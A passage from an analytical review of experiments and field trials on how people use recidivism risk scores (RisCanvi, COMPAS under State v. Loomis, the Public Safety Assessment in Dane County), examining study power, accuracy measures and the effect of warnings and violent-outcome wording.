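The specialists in crime and prisons considered extremely low risks unrealistic, since almost anyone might commit a crime at some point. That reasoning is sensible for crime in general, but for violent crime it would lead people to reject correct low estimates. The same specialists regarded any risk above 30% as high, whereas some of the data scientists did not consider even 50% high. Users therefore interpret the same percentage differently, whatever outcome it refers to.

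In the discussions, many participants admitted to rushing through the first few cases and slowing down when the model's estimate differed from theirs. The data scientists said they handled such differences by moving halfway towards the model's estimate. Data scientists revised 13% of cases, so if they moved halfway each time, their average weight of advice across all cases would be only about 0.07. The specialists in crime and prisons sometimes compromised in the same way, but kept their first estimate when they felt confident in it. Some of them believed they were seeing the real RisCanvi, even though they had been told otherwise in the introduction, so their reliance may reflect years of experience with that instrument.

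In their daily work, the professionals can also disagree with RisCanvi in ways that the experiment did not allow. Some said they offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another so that the final score matches their own view of the prisoner. When they do this, their agreement with the score doesn't show that they relied on it, because they have already influenced it. In the experiment, the items were already filled in, and the professionals missed being able to question them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi criticize laboratory studies more broadly for giving participants only consistent and relevant information.

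### Differences between the rounds

The question in round 3 added the word "violent" and replaced arrest with incarceration, and participants read a definition that those in round 2 did not. If reliance had changed, it would have been impossible to tell which of these differences was responsible. This is less of a problem for a null result, since the simplest explanation is that none of the changes mattered much, but their effects could also have cancelled out. For example, the word "violent" might have made people trust the advice less while the definition made them trust it more.

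Portela and colleagues also recruited separate groups for the two wordings, rather than randomly assigning participants to one. In round 2, 39% of participants answered all three questions of a numeracy test correctly, compared with 54% in round 3. More people in round 3 had postgraduate degrees (24% against about 16%). On the relative scale, people in round 3 were already less keen on automation before they saw any cases. Numeracy had no detectable relation to accuracy in this study, so that difference may not matter, but the groups could differ in other, unmeasured ways.

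The exclusions add to the uncertainty. In round 2, Portela and colleagues excluded 137 people who did not finish, or who finished too quickly or too slowly, and kept 146. They do not report how many they excluded from round 3. If people gave up for different reasons under the two wordings, those who remained would not be comparable even if the original groups had been.

Participants given the general wording also saw references to violence. Before the cases, every participant answered the question about automation, which referred to "violent criminal recidivism", and the list of items included a history of violence and a violent current offence. Someone in round 2 might easily have concluded that the study was about violence, in which case they would have learned little from the change in round 3.

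The model estimated violent recidivism in both round 2 and round 3. Keeping the advice the same helps to isolate the effect of the wording, but participants in round 2 gave the probability of arrest for any crime and then received an estimate for a rarer event. Careful participants would have had good reason to find the model's numbers too low if they had known how common each outcome was. In round 3, the question and the advice both concerned violence. The experiment therefore compared a question that didn't match the advice with one that did, whereas a court would want to compare two questions that each match their own advice.

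### Effects too small to detect

Portela and colleagues used a power calculation, which estimates how often an experiment of a given size would detect a real effect, to check whether their samples were large enough. They concluded that 88 people per group would give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That number fits a test for a change in one direction only. Since violent wording could plausibly raise or lower reliance, a test for changes in both directions is more suitable and would need about 105 people per group. The groups that received advice in rounds 2 and 3 had 63 to 66 people each.

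With 66 people per group, the smallest difference that such a test would detect 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/66) ≈ 0.49 standard deviations

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of passing it.

The smallest detectable difference between the wordings, half a standard deviation, is about as large as the average gain from the advice. The p-values for the improvement on the absolute scale in round 2 imply that individual AUCs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 to 0.18. If the gains varied by about as much, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.07 to 0.09, and the average gain was 0.083. Even if the violent wording had halved the benefit of the advice, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference.

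The observed differences of −0.004 and +0.003 are therefore less precise than they look. On the same assumptions, the margin of error for the difference on the absolute scale is about ±0.06. Combining the two scales reduces it to about ±0.04, which is still half the gain on the absolute scale. For online participants, violent wording is unlikely to have eliminated or doubled the benefit of the advice, but it could still have raised or lowered it by a smaller amount.

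The comparison is much weaker for professionals, because only six saw the violent wording and 25 saw the general wording. Even if all 25 had used the absolute scale, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. It could therefore miss a substantial difference in how judges or prison officers typically react to the two wordings.

Portela and colleagues report no test of the difference in gains. They write that they noticed no substantial change, and rightly caution that their results are not representative enough to show how different definitions of recidivism might matter in other contexts.

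### What AUC misses about reliance

AUC also does not measure how far people move towards the advice, and a larger sample would not have solved this problem. Suppose two participants each put one reoffender at 40% and one non-reoffender at 50%, and the model's estimates are 70% and 30%. The first participant moves a quarter of the way towards the model, to 47.5% and 45%, while the second adopts the model's estimates completely. Both participants now rank the pair correctly, so their AUC improves by the same amount, although the second relied on the advice four times as much as the first.

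The gain also depends on how good the advice is. In round 1, when the model's AUC on the test cases was only 0.61, people who saw its advice as a percentage gained 0.031. In round 2, when two cases had been changed and the advice was better, people on the absolute scale gained 0.083. The gains could differ even if people relied on the model equally in both rounds, because following poor advice brings little improvement.

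AUC also does not change when every estimate shifts by the same amount. If someone ranks all 11 test cases perfectly under the general wording and lowers every estimate by 20 percentage points under the violent wording, the drop does not affect their AUC.

| Wording | Estimate for the 3 reoffenders | Estimate for the 8 others | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.160 |
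| New violent crime | 40% | 20% | 1 | 0.127 |

The AUC stays at 1, but the Brier score improves. This matters because the violent wording should generally lower estimates without necessarily changing the order of the cases.

The Brier scores suggest that this fall did not happen. On the absolute scale, online participants' first estimates scored 0.265 under the general wording and 0.263 under the violent wording. The control groups scored 0.262 and 0.261. If everyone had lowered their estimates by the same amount d, the Brier score would have changed by

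d² − 2d × (average estimate − share of reoffenders)

In 27% of the cases, the person reoffended. If the average estimate under the general wording was 50%, a fall of 10 points would have improved the Brier score by about 0.035, or by about 0.015 if the average was 40%. The observed improvements were 0.002 and 0.001. Portela and colleagues do not give the average estimates, but Singh and Castillo cite the study as evidence that both laypeople and experts overestimate recidivism, so the average was probably well above 27%. The scores also suggest that the estimates were poor. Before the advice, participants did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% for every case.

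People seem to have given much the same probabilities whether the question was about arrest for any crime or incarceration for a violent one. Lin and colleagues' results without feedback fit the same pattern. The experiment could still have missed a shift of a few points by chance, and some participants might have raised their estimates while others lowered theirs. But if most people treated the two questions as the same, equal reliance is unsurprising and would not show that people trust the two kinds of prediction equally when they have the difference in mind.

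After participants saw the advice, their Brier scores on the absolute scale were 0.240 under the general wording and 0.239 under the violent wording, improvements of 0.025 and 0.024. These improvements are better evidence about reliance than the matching AUC gains, because a participant who moved much further towards the model would usually change the level of their estimates as well as the order. The similar improvements make a large difference in average reliance between the two wordings less likely, at least among online participants.

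The relative scale is less helpful because a relative score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending, so a Brier score calculated from these scores has no clear meaning. The Brier score improved by 0.002 under the general wording and worsened by 0.007 under the violent wording, even though the AUC rose under both.

A better analysis may be possible with the existing data. The software recorded each person's first estimate, the model's advice and the revised estimate, and Portela and colleagues offer the interaction data on request. Anyone with those records could calculate revision rates and the weight of advice separately for each wording.

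### RisCanvi outside the experiment

The version of RisCanvi that Singh and Castillo described in 2026 also uses logistic regression, but its training data record penal recidivism, which differs from the outcome in either of the experiment's questions. Penal recidivism means that within five years of release a person commits a crime, violent or not, for which they enter prison to serve a sentence. Because courts are slow, some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their previous sentence, and these returns do not count.

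The real instrument also rarely gives warnings. Singh and Castillo tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended by this definition. RisCanvi missed 84% of the reoffenders and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. By these figures, it flagged about 155 people, roughly 86 of whom reoffended. Professionals therefore see far more reassuring scores than alarming ones. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people gave more weight to advice that was higher than their own estimate, so the direction of the advice may matter more in practice than the name of the outcome. A 2024 external audit by the company Dribia, summarised by Singh and Castillo, also found a high rate of missed reoffenders and significant differences in false alarms between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

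Martínez Cristóbal, of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, has led professionals to disregard their own judgement when using RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of violence against women. The specialists in Portela and colleagues' experiment do not fit that description very well, since they left their first estimate unchanged in 63% of cases. In the experiment, however, they risked no blame for disagreeing with the model.

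A score can still influence decisions after staff overrule it. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 report in the newspaper *Público* about cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and explained why, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. The psychologists in the focus groups also worried that judges might set aside a professional's report in favour of the instrument's result. Prosecutors and judges could therefore rely on the scores differently from the staff who fill in the items, but the experiment included only those staff. Singh and Castillo recommend testing any new version with its actual users to find out whether they understand the scores and make more accurate decisions with them.

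## The Wisconsin warnings, tested with general and violent predictions

Wisconsin judges may consult COMPAS scores for general and violent recidivism at sentencing, but written warnings must accompany the scores. The state's supreme court introduced this rule in 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis. Researchers have since tested whether such warnings change how people use the advice, including advice about violent crime.

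### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, Judge Scott Horne received a report that included Loomis's COMPAS results. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the results were three bars showing his risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism, and he scored high on all three.

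The prosecutor mentioned each of the three risks separately. Horne merged them, calling Loomis a "high risk to the community" and "extremely high risk to re-offend". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Because all three scores were high, Horne didn't need to specify which kind of reoffending mattered, so the case doesn't show whether he gave the violent score more weight than the general one.

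The report to the judge already contained a warning against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but Horne cited the scores in refusing probation.

Loomis appealed, arguing that this use of COMPAS violated the right to due process, or fair legal procedure. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so defendants cannot check it. The tool also compares a defendant with a group, although a sentence should fit the individual, and it takes gender into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, added that a court doesn't know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

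The supreme court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the scores. According to ProPublica, they must receive these warnings:

- COMPAS is a proprietary product, so its inner workings may not be transparent.
- Nobody has yet cross-validated it for Wisconsin, that is, checked its accuracy on the state's own population.
- Studies have raised questions about whether its scores are racially disproportionate.
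- Risk-assessment instruments need constant testing and adjustment as populations change.

Judges also may not treat a score as the "determinative factor" in choosing between prison and probation. They may still use it to find prison-bound offenders who could go to an alternative programme, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision (ABA Journal, *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*).

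None of these four warnings distinguishes general from violent recidivism or mentions that most of COMPAS's predictions of violence in Florida were wrong. A judge could read every warning and still assume that a high score for violent recidivism means violence is likely.

In comments to ProPublica, Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School praised the ruling for its detailed treatment of the instruments' limits but doubted that judges could follow it. He said that, other things being equal, a high score makes someone much less likely to avoid prison. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is harsher, arguing that the court eased its own worries about COMPAS by pointing to judges' discretion, without reducing the harm the scores might do.

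Nobody can check Horne's claim that the sentence would have been the same without the risk scores, because Horne saw them before sentencing Loomis. In an experiment, participants can answer before seeing the advice and again afterward, so researchers can compare the two answers.

### Fifty Florida cases before and after advice

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi recorded both answers. They recruited 103 Americans through Prolific, about three-quarters of whom reported having served on a jury. Each participant judged 50 defendants, whom the researchers had picked at random from the Florida cases in Dressel and Farid's study.

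Participants first predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence. They then saw a computer program's yes/no prediction and a reminder that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered both questions again. The program was a logistic regression that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had fitted to the Florida records. They did not use COMPAS because its makers do not reveal how it calculates a score, so it is not entirely clear what the score predicts.

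The program predicted a new crime for 16 of the 50 defendants, and police records show one for 24. (The paper's text gives 18, but its table of answers implies 16, which also fits the accuracy of 68%.) The program missed 12 of the 24 reoffenders and wrongly predicted a new crime for four other defendants.

The advice had little effect. Participants revised 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. In 72% of cases, they already agreed with the program and had no reason to revise. They switched to the program's answer in 340 (23%) of the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with it. The other 50 revisions went against advice they had agreed with at first.

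Participants would have done better to switch to the program's prediction more often. When two yes/no predictions differ, exactly one is right, so the two accuracy figures and the rate of agreement imply that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements. A participant who always deferred to it would have been right 68% of the time. Participants also don't seem to have told good advice from bad, since only about 59% of their revisions replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

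Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that reassuring advice had the stronger effect. Participants revised 8.45% of their answers when the program predicted no new crime, but only 5.7% when it predicted one. These percentages include all the cases in which the participant already agreed with the program. Before the advice, participants predicted a crime 48% of the time and the program did so only 32% of the time, so they had far more opportunities to disagree with a reassuring prediction than with an alarming one. If only disagreements count, the paper's figures imply the opposite pattern:

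| Program's prediction | Participants first disagreed | Then switched to the program's answer | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crime | 309 | 87 | 28% |
| No new crime | 1,149 | 253 | 22% |

The gap of six percentage points could be chance, since the same 103 people gave all the answers. But it is in the same direction as the much larger gap Fogliato and colleagues found, and it seems consistent with how often American judges override recommendations to release a defendant. The method of counting revisions would matter even more for violent crime, because people greatly overpredict violence. Most of their disagreements would be with reassuring advice, so a count of all revisions could make that advice look persuasive even if they rejected most of it.

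Advice may also make people more confident without changing their answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' confidence after the advice was about one point higher when the program had agreed with their first prediction. Part of this difference may come from easy cases, in which people are confident and also tend to agree with the program. Still, Horne described using COMPAS to corroborate a view reached on other grounds, and a judge who becomes surer of a harsh sentence in this way may be less open to arguments against it, even if the sentence stays the same.

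### Feedback and payment

Another 100 people, in five groups of 20, learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback had no detectable effect on how often they revised their predictions. In four of the groups, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also ordered the cases so that the first 20 cases contained mostly correct advice, mostly wrong advice, mostly predictions of a new crime, or mostly predictions of no new crime. The order had no detectable effect either.

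They then paid five new groups of about 20 people according to their answers. One group gained £0.20 for each right prediction and lost £0.20 for each wrong one. In two others, one kind of mistake cost £0.50 and the other £0.10. The last two groups earned £0.10 whenever they followed the program, whether or not it was right, and different amounts when they overrode it.

| Payment | Predictions revised after advice | Accuracy after advice |
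|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| Same stake for every prediction | 7.4% | 59.6% |
| Larger penalty for false alarms | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Larger penalty for missed reoffenders | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| Weak reward for following the program | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong reward for following the program | 15.5% | 64.5% |

Only the rewards for following the program had a statistically significant effect on revisions. The weak reward is a curious case. Participants who overrode the program gained £0.50 if they were right and lost £0.20 if they were wrong. With a chance p of being right, overriding the program paid more than following it if

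0.50p − 0.20(1 − p) > 0.10, or p > 43%

So participants should have overridden the program even when they thought it slightly more likely than they were to be right. Under the strong reward, where a correct override gained £0.20 and a wrong one cost £0.50, the break-even point was 86%. Yet the two groups revised their predictions at similar rates. Participants seem to have responded to the idea that following the program paid, without working out how much. Some revisions under the weak reward may also have been deliberate bets against the program.

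The penalty for missed reoffenders most closely resembles what violent wording might do in court, where releasing someone who then commits a violent crime is an especially serious mistake. Before seeing any advice, participants who faced this penalty predicted a new crime 10.9 percentage points more often than unpaid participants. After the advice, they revised only one percentage point more of their predictions, well within the margin of error of nearly four points. The penalty made people more pessimistic without clearly making them rely more on the program. If violent wording works the same way, someone who compared only final answers could mistake that pessimism for trust in an alarming score.

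### Warnings added to the advice

Everyone in these experiments saw the reminder about the program's 68% accuracy, so its effect is unknown. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) varied the warnings in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. According to a summary of the same title by the research network Max Planck Law, 878 Americans with jury experience judged 50 past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. Participants estimated the likelihood of recidivism and decided whether to grant bail, so the researchers could compare predictions with decisions.

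| Version of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin's warnings | Likelihood estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Information about the low accuracy of machine predictions as well | Essentially the same |
| Wisconsin's warnings, with no decision before the advice | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More violent cases, with predictions of general crime | No change in the results |
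| More violent cases, with predictions of violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback, and payment for finding the truth | Small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

The warnings changed participants' estimates, so participants evidently took them in. Legal jargon is also unlikely to be why the warnings didn't affect bail decisions, since one version was in plain language. A simpler explanation is that a bail decision changes only when the estimated risk crosses the level a person will tolerate. People may also decide partly on grounds unrelated to risk, such as the seriousness of the charge.

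Another possible reason is that people like to stay consistent with what they have already decided. Engel and Grgić-Hlača therefore removed the initial decision in one version, but the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions. Timing did matter in a lie-detection experiment by Serra-Garcia and a co-author, in which participants watched contestants talk on a television game show and predicted whether they would cooperate. Participants relied more on an algorithm's flags when they saw the flags before the video rather than after it. Fogliato and colleagues found no such increase in reliance when people saw advice about rearrest early, so the effect may depend on the task.

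The result for the graphical warnings is the most troubling, because participants mostly rejected advice that would have helped them. Any warning that makes people more sceptical of all advice can be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. In the 2019 experiment, the program was right in 64% of disagreements, so ignoring it in 100 more of them would have produced 64 mistakes and avoided 36. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found a worse effect, because their participants became particularly sceptical of the better advice. None of Wisconsin's warnings helps a judge tell which individual scores are wrong.

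The study had 878 participants and nine conditions, which were the versions in the table plus a group that saw no warnings. If Engel and Grgić-Hlača divided the participants equally, each condition had just under 100 people. A comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations, so much smaller effects on bail decisions could easily have gone undetected.

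A separate online experiment tested only the warning about race. Its 225 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, judged 40 Florida defendants. One group of 75 saw no score, another saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a sentence about studies that raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The groups' accuracy was 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% respectively, and neither the score nor the warning made a significant difference. When asked how they had used the scores, participants did not mention the warning.

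COMPAS scores influenced participants, even though showing the true scores had not made them more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lowered every defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of 0 and 10. Participants' own risk ratings averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones. The two sets of scores were at most six points apart, so the ratings moved by at least a third of the difference between them. The follow-up did not include the warning, so it is unknown whether a warning would have weakened the scores' influence.

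Wisconsin's court was protecting a defendant's right to a fair procedure. A judge can understand the limits of COMPAS, weigh everything else and still reach the same sentence, and the experiments do not show that such a judge has done anything wrong. But they do weaken the case for treating the warnings as a safeguard against bad scores. It is also unclear whether judges rely too heavily on the scores to begin with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the research they reviewed, and in Virginia a sentencing instrument's influence declined over time. If judges already override good advice too often, a warning that makes them more sceptical would be of little use.

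### Predictions of general and violent crime

Engel and Grgić-Hlača also checked whether their results depended on the kind of crime. They included more cases in which defendants had committed violent crime than a random selection would contain. Participants saw these cases with machine predictions of general crime in one version and violent crime in another. Max Planck Law reports that the results stayed the same in both.

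If "committed violent crime" refers to the new offence, there is a good reason to oversample. At Florida's base rate of 11%, a random set of 50 defendants would include only five or six who went on to commit a violent crime, too few to show much about how people treat correct predictions of violence. The phrase could also refer to the current charge, in which case participants would have read about more violent charges and might have been thinking more about violence.

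Using both general and violent predictions helps to separate the effect of the cases from that of the predicted outcome. If Engel and Grgić-Hlača had tested only violent cases with violent predictions and found a change, either the cases or the predictions could have caused it. They also tested violent cases with general predictions, which changed the cases but kept the predicted outcome the same. They could then compare general with violent predictions on a similar selection of cases.

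That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the word "violent", because a program that predicts violent crime will not flag the same people as one that predicts any crime. A habitual shoplifter may have a high risk of reoffending and a low risk of violence, so a participant could receive opposite advice about the same person. In the Catalan experiment, by contrast, Portela and colleagues changed the question while keeping the advice the same.

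A different set of flags could affect reliance even if nobody noticed the name of the outcome. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, propose a model in which people have a limited capacity to act on alarming predictions and respond less as they see more of them:

chance of following the next piece of advice = b − f(share of high-risk predictions so far)

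Here b is the person's starting level of reliance and f is a function that increases with the share. Suppose b is 50% and f is half the share. A user who has seen high-risk predictions in 32% of cases will follow the next piece of advice 34% of the time. If a program for violent crime flags only 12% of cases as high-risk, the user will follow its advice 44% of the time. The user would seem to trust predictions of violence more, but only because fewer of them are high-risk.

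Raji and Liu also model a loss of trust in which people follow the advice less as they see it fail more often. Predictions of violent crime usually produce more false alarms for every correct warning, so feedback could damage trust in them more. These models draw on psychology and economics to describe how people might behave, and the evidence from the 50 Florida cases does not support them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no change in reliance when participants first saw mostly alarming advice or mostly wrong advice, but with only 20 people in each group, they could have detected only large effects.

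The unchanged results also mainly concern warnings. In the summary, the central finding is that warnings alter estimates and confidence but not bail decisions, and this held for both general and violent predictions. People could still have relied more on one kind of prediction than the other. For example, if participants had followed general predictions in 20% of disagreements and violent predictions in 40%, with or without warnings, the warnings would have had no effect on either rate, but people would have relied twice as much on the violent predictions.

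Even for the warnings, a difference between the two kinds of prediction would be hard to detect. Testing whether a warning works differently for violent crime requires comparing its effect on violent predictions with its effect on general ones, which involves four groups instead of two. With 98 people in each group, the smallest difference that the experiment would detect 80% of the time rises from 0.40 to about 0.57 standard deviations. A warning could therefore have been moderately more effective for predictions of violence without the experiment detecting the difference.

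Finally, oversampling makes violence more common in the experiment than it is in court. This may remove the main practical problem with predictions of violence, that most are false alarms. A program whose flags are correct 24% of the time at a base rate of 11% would be correct 63% of the time if violent offenders made up 40% of the cases. Participants who found its advice plausible in the experiment might find it much less plausible in court.

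### Risk scores and the weight given to risk

The Wisconsin warnings concern the accuracy of the scores, but even a perfectly accurate score could change how judges decide. It might draw their attention to risk and away from other considerations, such as the harm detention does to a defendant. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 American participants from Mechanical Turk. Some acted as judges deciding on pretrial release, and others decided on government loans for home improvements.

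Earlier studies had shown that scores can change decisions. In an experiment with 340 judges, a risk assessment made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a well-off one. Green and Chen point out that a score could produce such a result by changing how risky judges think each defendant is, or by changing how much risk matters to them.

Green and Chen separated these explanations by comparing decisions at the same level of perceived risk. Suppose two participants both believe a defendant has a 40% risk, but only one has seen a score. If people who have seen a score are more likely to detain at that level, the score has affected their decisions in some way besides changing their risk estimates.

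The risk assessment changed how participants responded to perceived risk in both settings. In the loan setting, it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial setting, it made them respond more strongly to differences in risk. In a hypothetical example, participants without a score might detain 30% of defendants they consider 30% risky and 50% of those they consider 50% risky. With a score, they might detain 28% and 56%, so the same difference in perceived risk leads to a larger difference in detention rates. If participants perceive Black defendants as riskier on average, the racial gap in detention widens. In the experiment, this stronger response to risk increased the gap by 1.9%.

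The pretrial effect is small. Green and Chen acknowledge that laypeople in an experiment do not behave exactly like judges, but they cite research showing that judges have many of the same cognitive and racial biases. Even a small shift, which nobody would have voted for, could matter if it affected every bail hearing in a state.

These results are compatible with those of Engel and Grgić-Hlača, who compared people who saw advice with people who saw the same advice and a warning. If the advice made both groups give more weight to risk, this comparison would not reveal it. The warnings would not necessarily correct it either, because a judge can accept that a score is unreliable and still focus mainly on risk after seeing it. Wisconsin's rule that a score may not be the determinative factor is aimed more directly at this problem, but a judge who believes the sentence would have been the same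 without the score has no way of noticing that the score made risk weigh more heavily.

Naming a violent outcome might further increase the weight people give to risk. Green and Chen based their hypothesis partly on research showing that people try harder to avoid a loss when someone draws attention to it, and a violent crime is a more vivid loss than a missed court date. Their pretrial task concerned the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court or be arrested before trial, so it does not show how much effect naming a violent outcome would have. Researchers could use Green and Chen's method to measure how much readier people are to detain someone over a violent crime at the same perceived risk, by asking for both an estimate and a decision under each wording. Judges and legislators would then have to decide how much of that difference was justified.

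## The violence flag in the Dane County bail trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on bail received the Public Safety Assessment in about half of 1,891 real cases. The assessment scores the risk of any new crime from 1 to 6 but reports the risk of a new violent crime as a yes/no flag. Seeing the assessment hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, although it brought the judge's decisions somewhat closer to the recommendations. The flag always came with the rest of the assessment, so the trial can't show how much of this shift the flag caused.

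### The scores and the flag

The assessment covers the period between arrest and the end of the case. Court staff look up nine facts, of which age is the only demographic one, and add up points for each of three outcomes. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points:

| Factor | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent current charge | 0 | 0 | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
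| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both misdemeanour and felony) | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | 0 |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |

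Staff convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. For violence, a total of 4 or more out of 7 points triggers the flag. A person with 3 points therefore gets the same "no" as a person with none, and a "yes" comes without a probability.

In Dane County, a set of rules called the Decision Making Framework turned the scores into a recommendation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version with two options. A signature bond releases people on their signed promise to return, while cash bail requires them to deposit money first. The framework recommended a signature bond if the scores for missing court and new crime were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail, regardless of their scores, for anyone who had a violence flag, faced one of several serious violent charges or had been extradited.

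Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man after a bar fight, on a violent but not serious charge. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for misdemeanour shoplifting. He has never missed court or been to jail.

- **Missing court:** 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 2, which converts to a score of 3.
- **New crime:** 3 points for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 4, which also converts to a score of 3.
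- **New violent crime:** 2 points for the current charge, 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 4, which raises the flag.

With two scores of 3, he would qualify for a signature bond, but the flag changes the recommendation to cash bail. If police had instead arrested him for shoplifting again, he would have only 2 points for violence and no flag. His two scores would be the same, because a violent current charge counts only towards the flag.

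The flag also depends heavily on whether the current charge is violent. Without a violent current charge, a person can reach 4 points only with a pending charge and at least three violent convictions. Most people with a flag are therefore probably facing a violent charge, which the judge already knows about. This limits how much the flag can add to the judge's own assessment.

### From "criminal activity" to "criminal arrest"

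The names of the predicted outcomes have changed since the assessment was introduced. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), published by the charity that created the instrument, uses "new criminal activity" and "new violent criminal activity", as does the Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (May 2018). By May 2020, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes guidance on the assessment, was using "new criminal arrest" and "new violent criminal arrest", so the change seems to have come between those two dates.

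Neither the 2020 document nor *How the PSA Works*, the current guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, gives a reason for the change in terms. The reason is probably accuracy. Both documents define the outcome as an arrest while on pretrial release, whether police take the person into custody or issue a citation or summons. The older terms refer to "activity", which an arrest does not prove. Those terms remain in use elsewhere, for example in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.

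The 2020 tables use the same points and cutoffs as those in Dane County, where the researchers used the older terms. If a court changed the terms on its forms but not the scoring, researchers could test the effect of outcome wording by comparing bail decisions just before and just after the change for people with the same scores. This would test the difference between "activity" and "arrest" rather than between general and violent crime, but it would involve judges making decisions with real consequences.

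### Design of the trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County study as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered first appearance hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person. One judge made all the decisions studied.

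A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the two scores, the violence flag, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information they were based on. The judge got no printout for odd-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

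In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's criminal record, job or family. The trial therefore compares decisions made with and without the assessment by a judge who already knew a good deal about the case.

The published analyses cover each person's first case from the first 12 months, with one year of follow-up. Of the 1,891 people, 523 (28%) had a record of new criminal activity and 109 (6%) had a record of new violent criminal activity.

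| | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The share of signature bonds differed by only 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The assessment is therefore unlikely to have made this judge much harsher or more lenient overall. Violent activity differed by 1.1 points, which is also well within its margin of error of about two points.

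The judge may have learned from the printouts and applied the same reasoning in cases without them, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike. Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions depended on how many people had received the assessment on the previous hearing date, and found no sign that they did. But the test could reliably detect only large effects. It would also miss slow learning, because a judge who had learned the scoring rules after a few months could use them every day, regardless of how many people had received the assessment on the previous hearing date.

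### Movement towards the recommendations

The totals stayed stable even though some decisions shifted in both directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the framework's recommendation, which they could calculate even when the judge had not seen it.

| Recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
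|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

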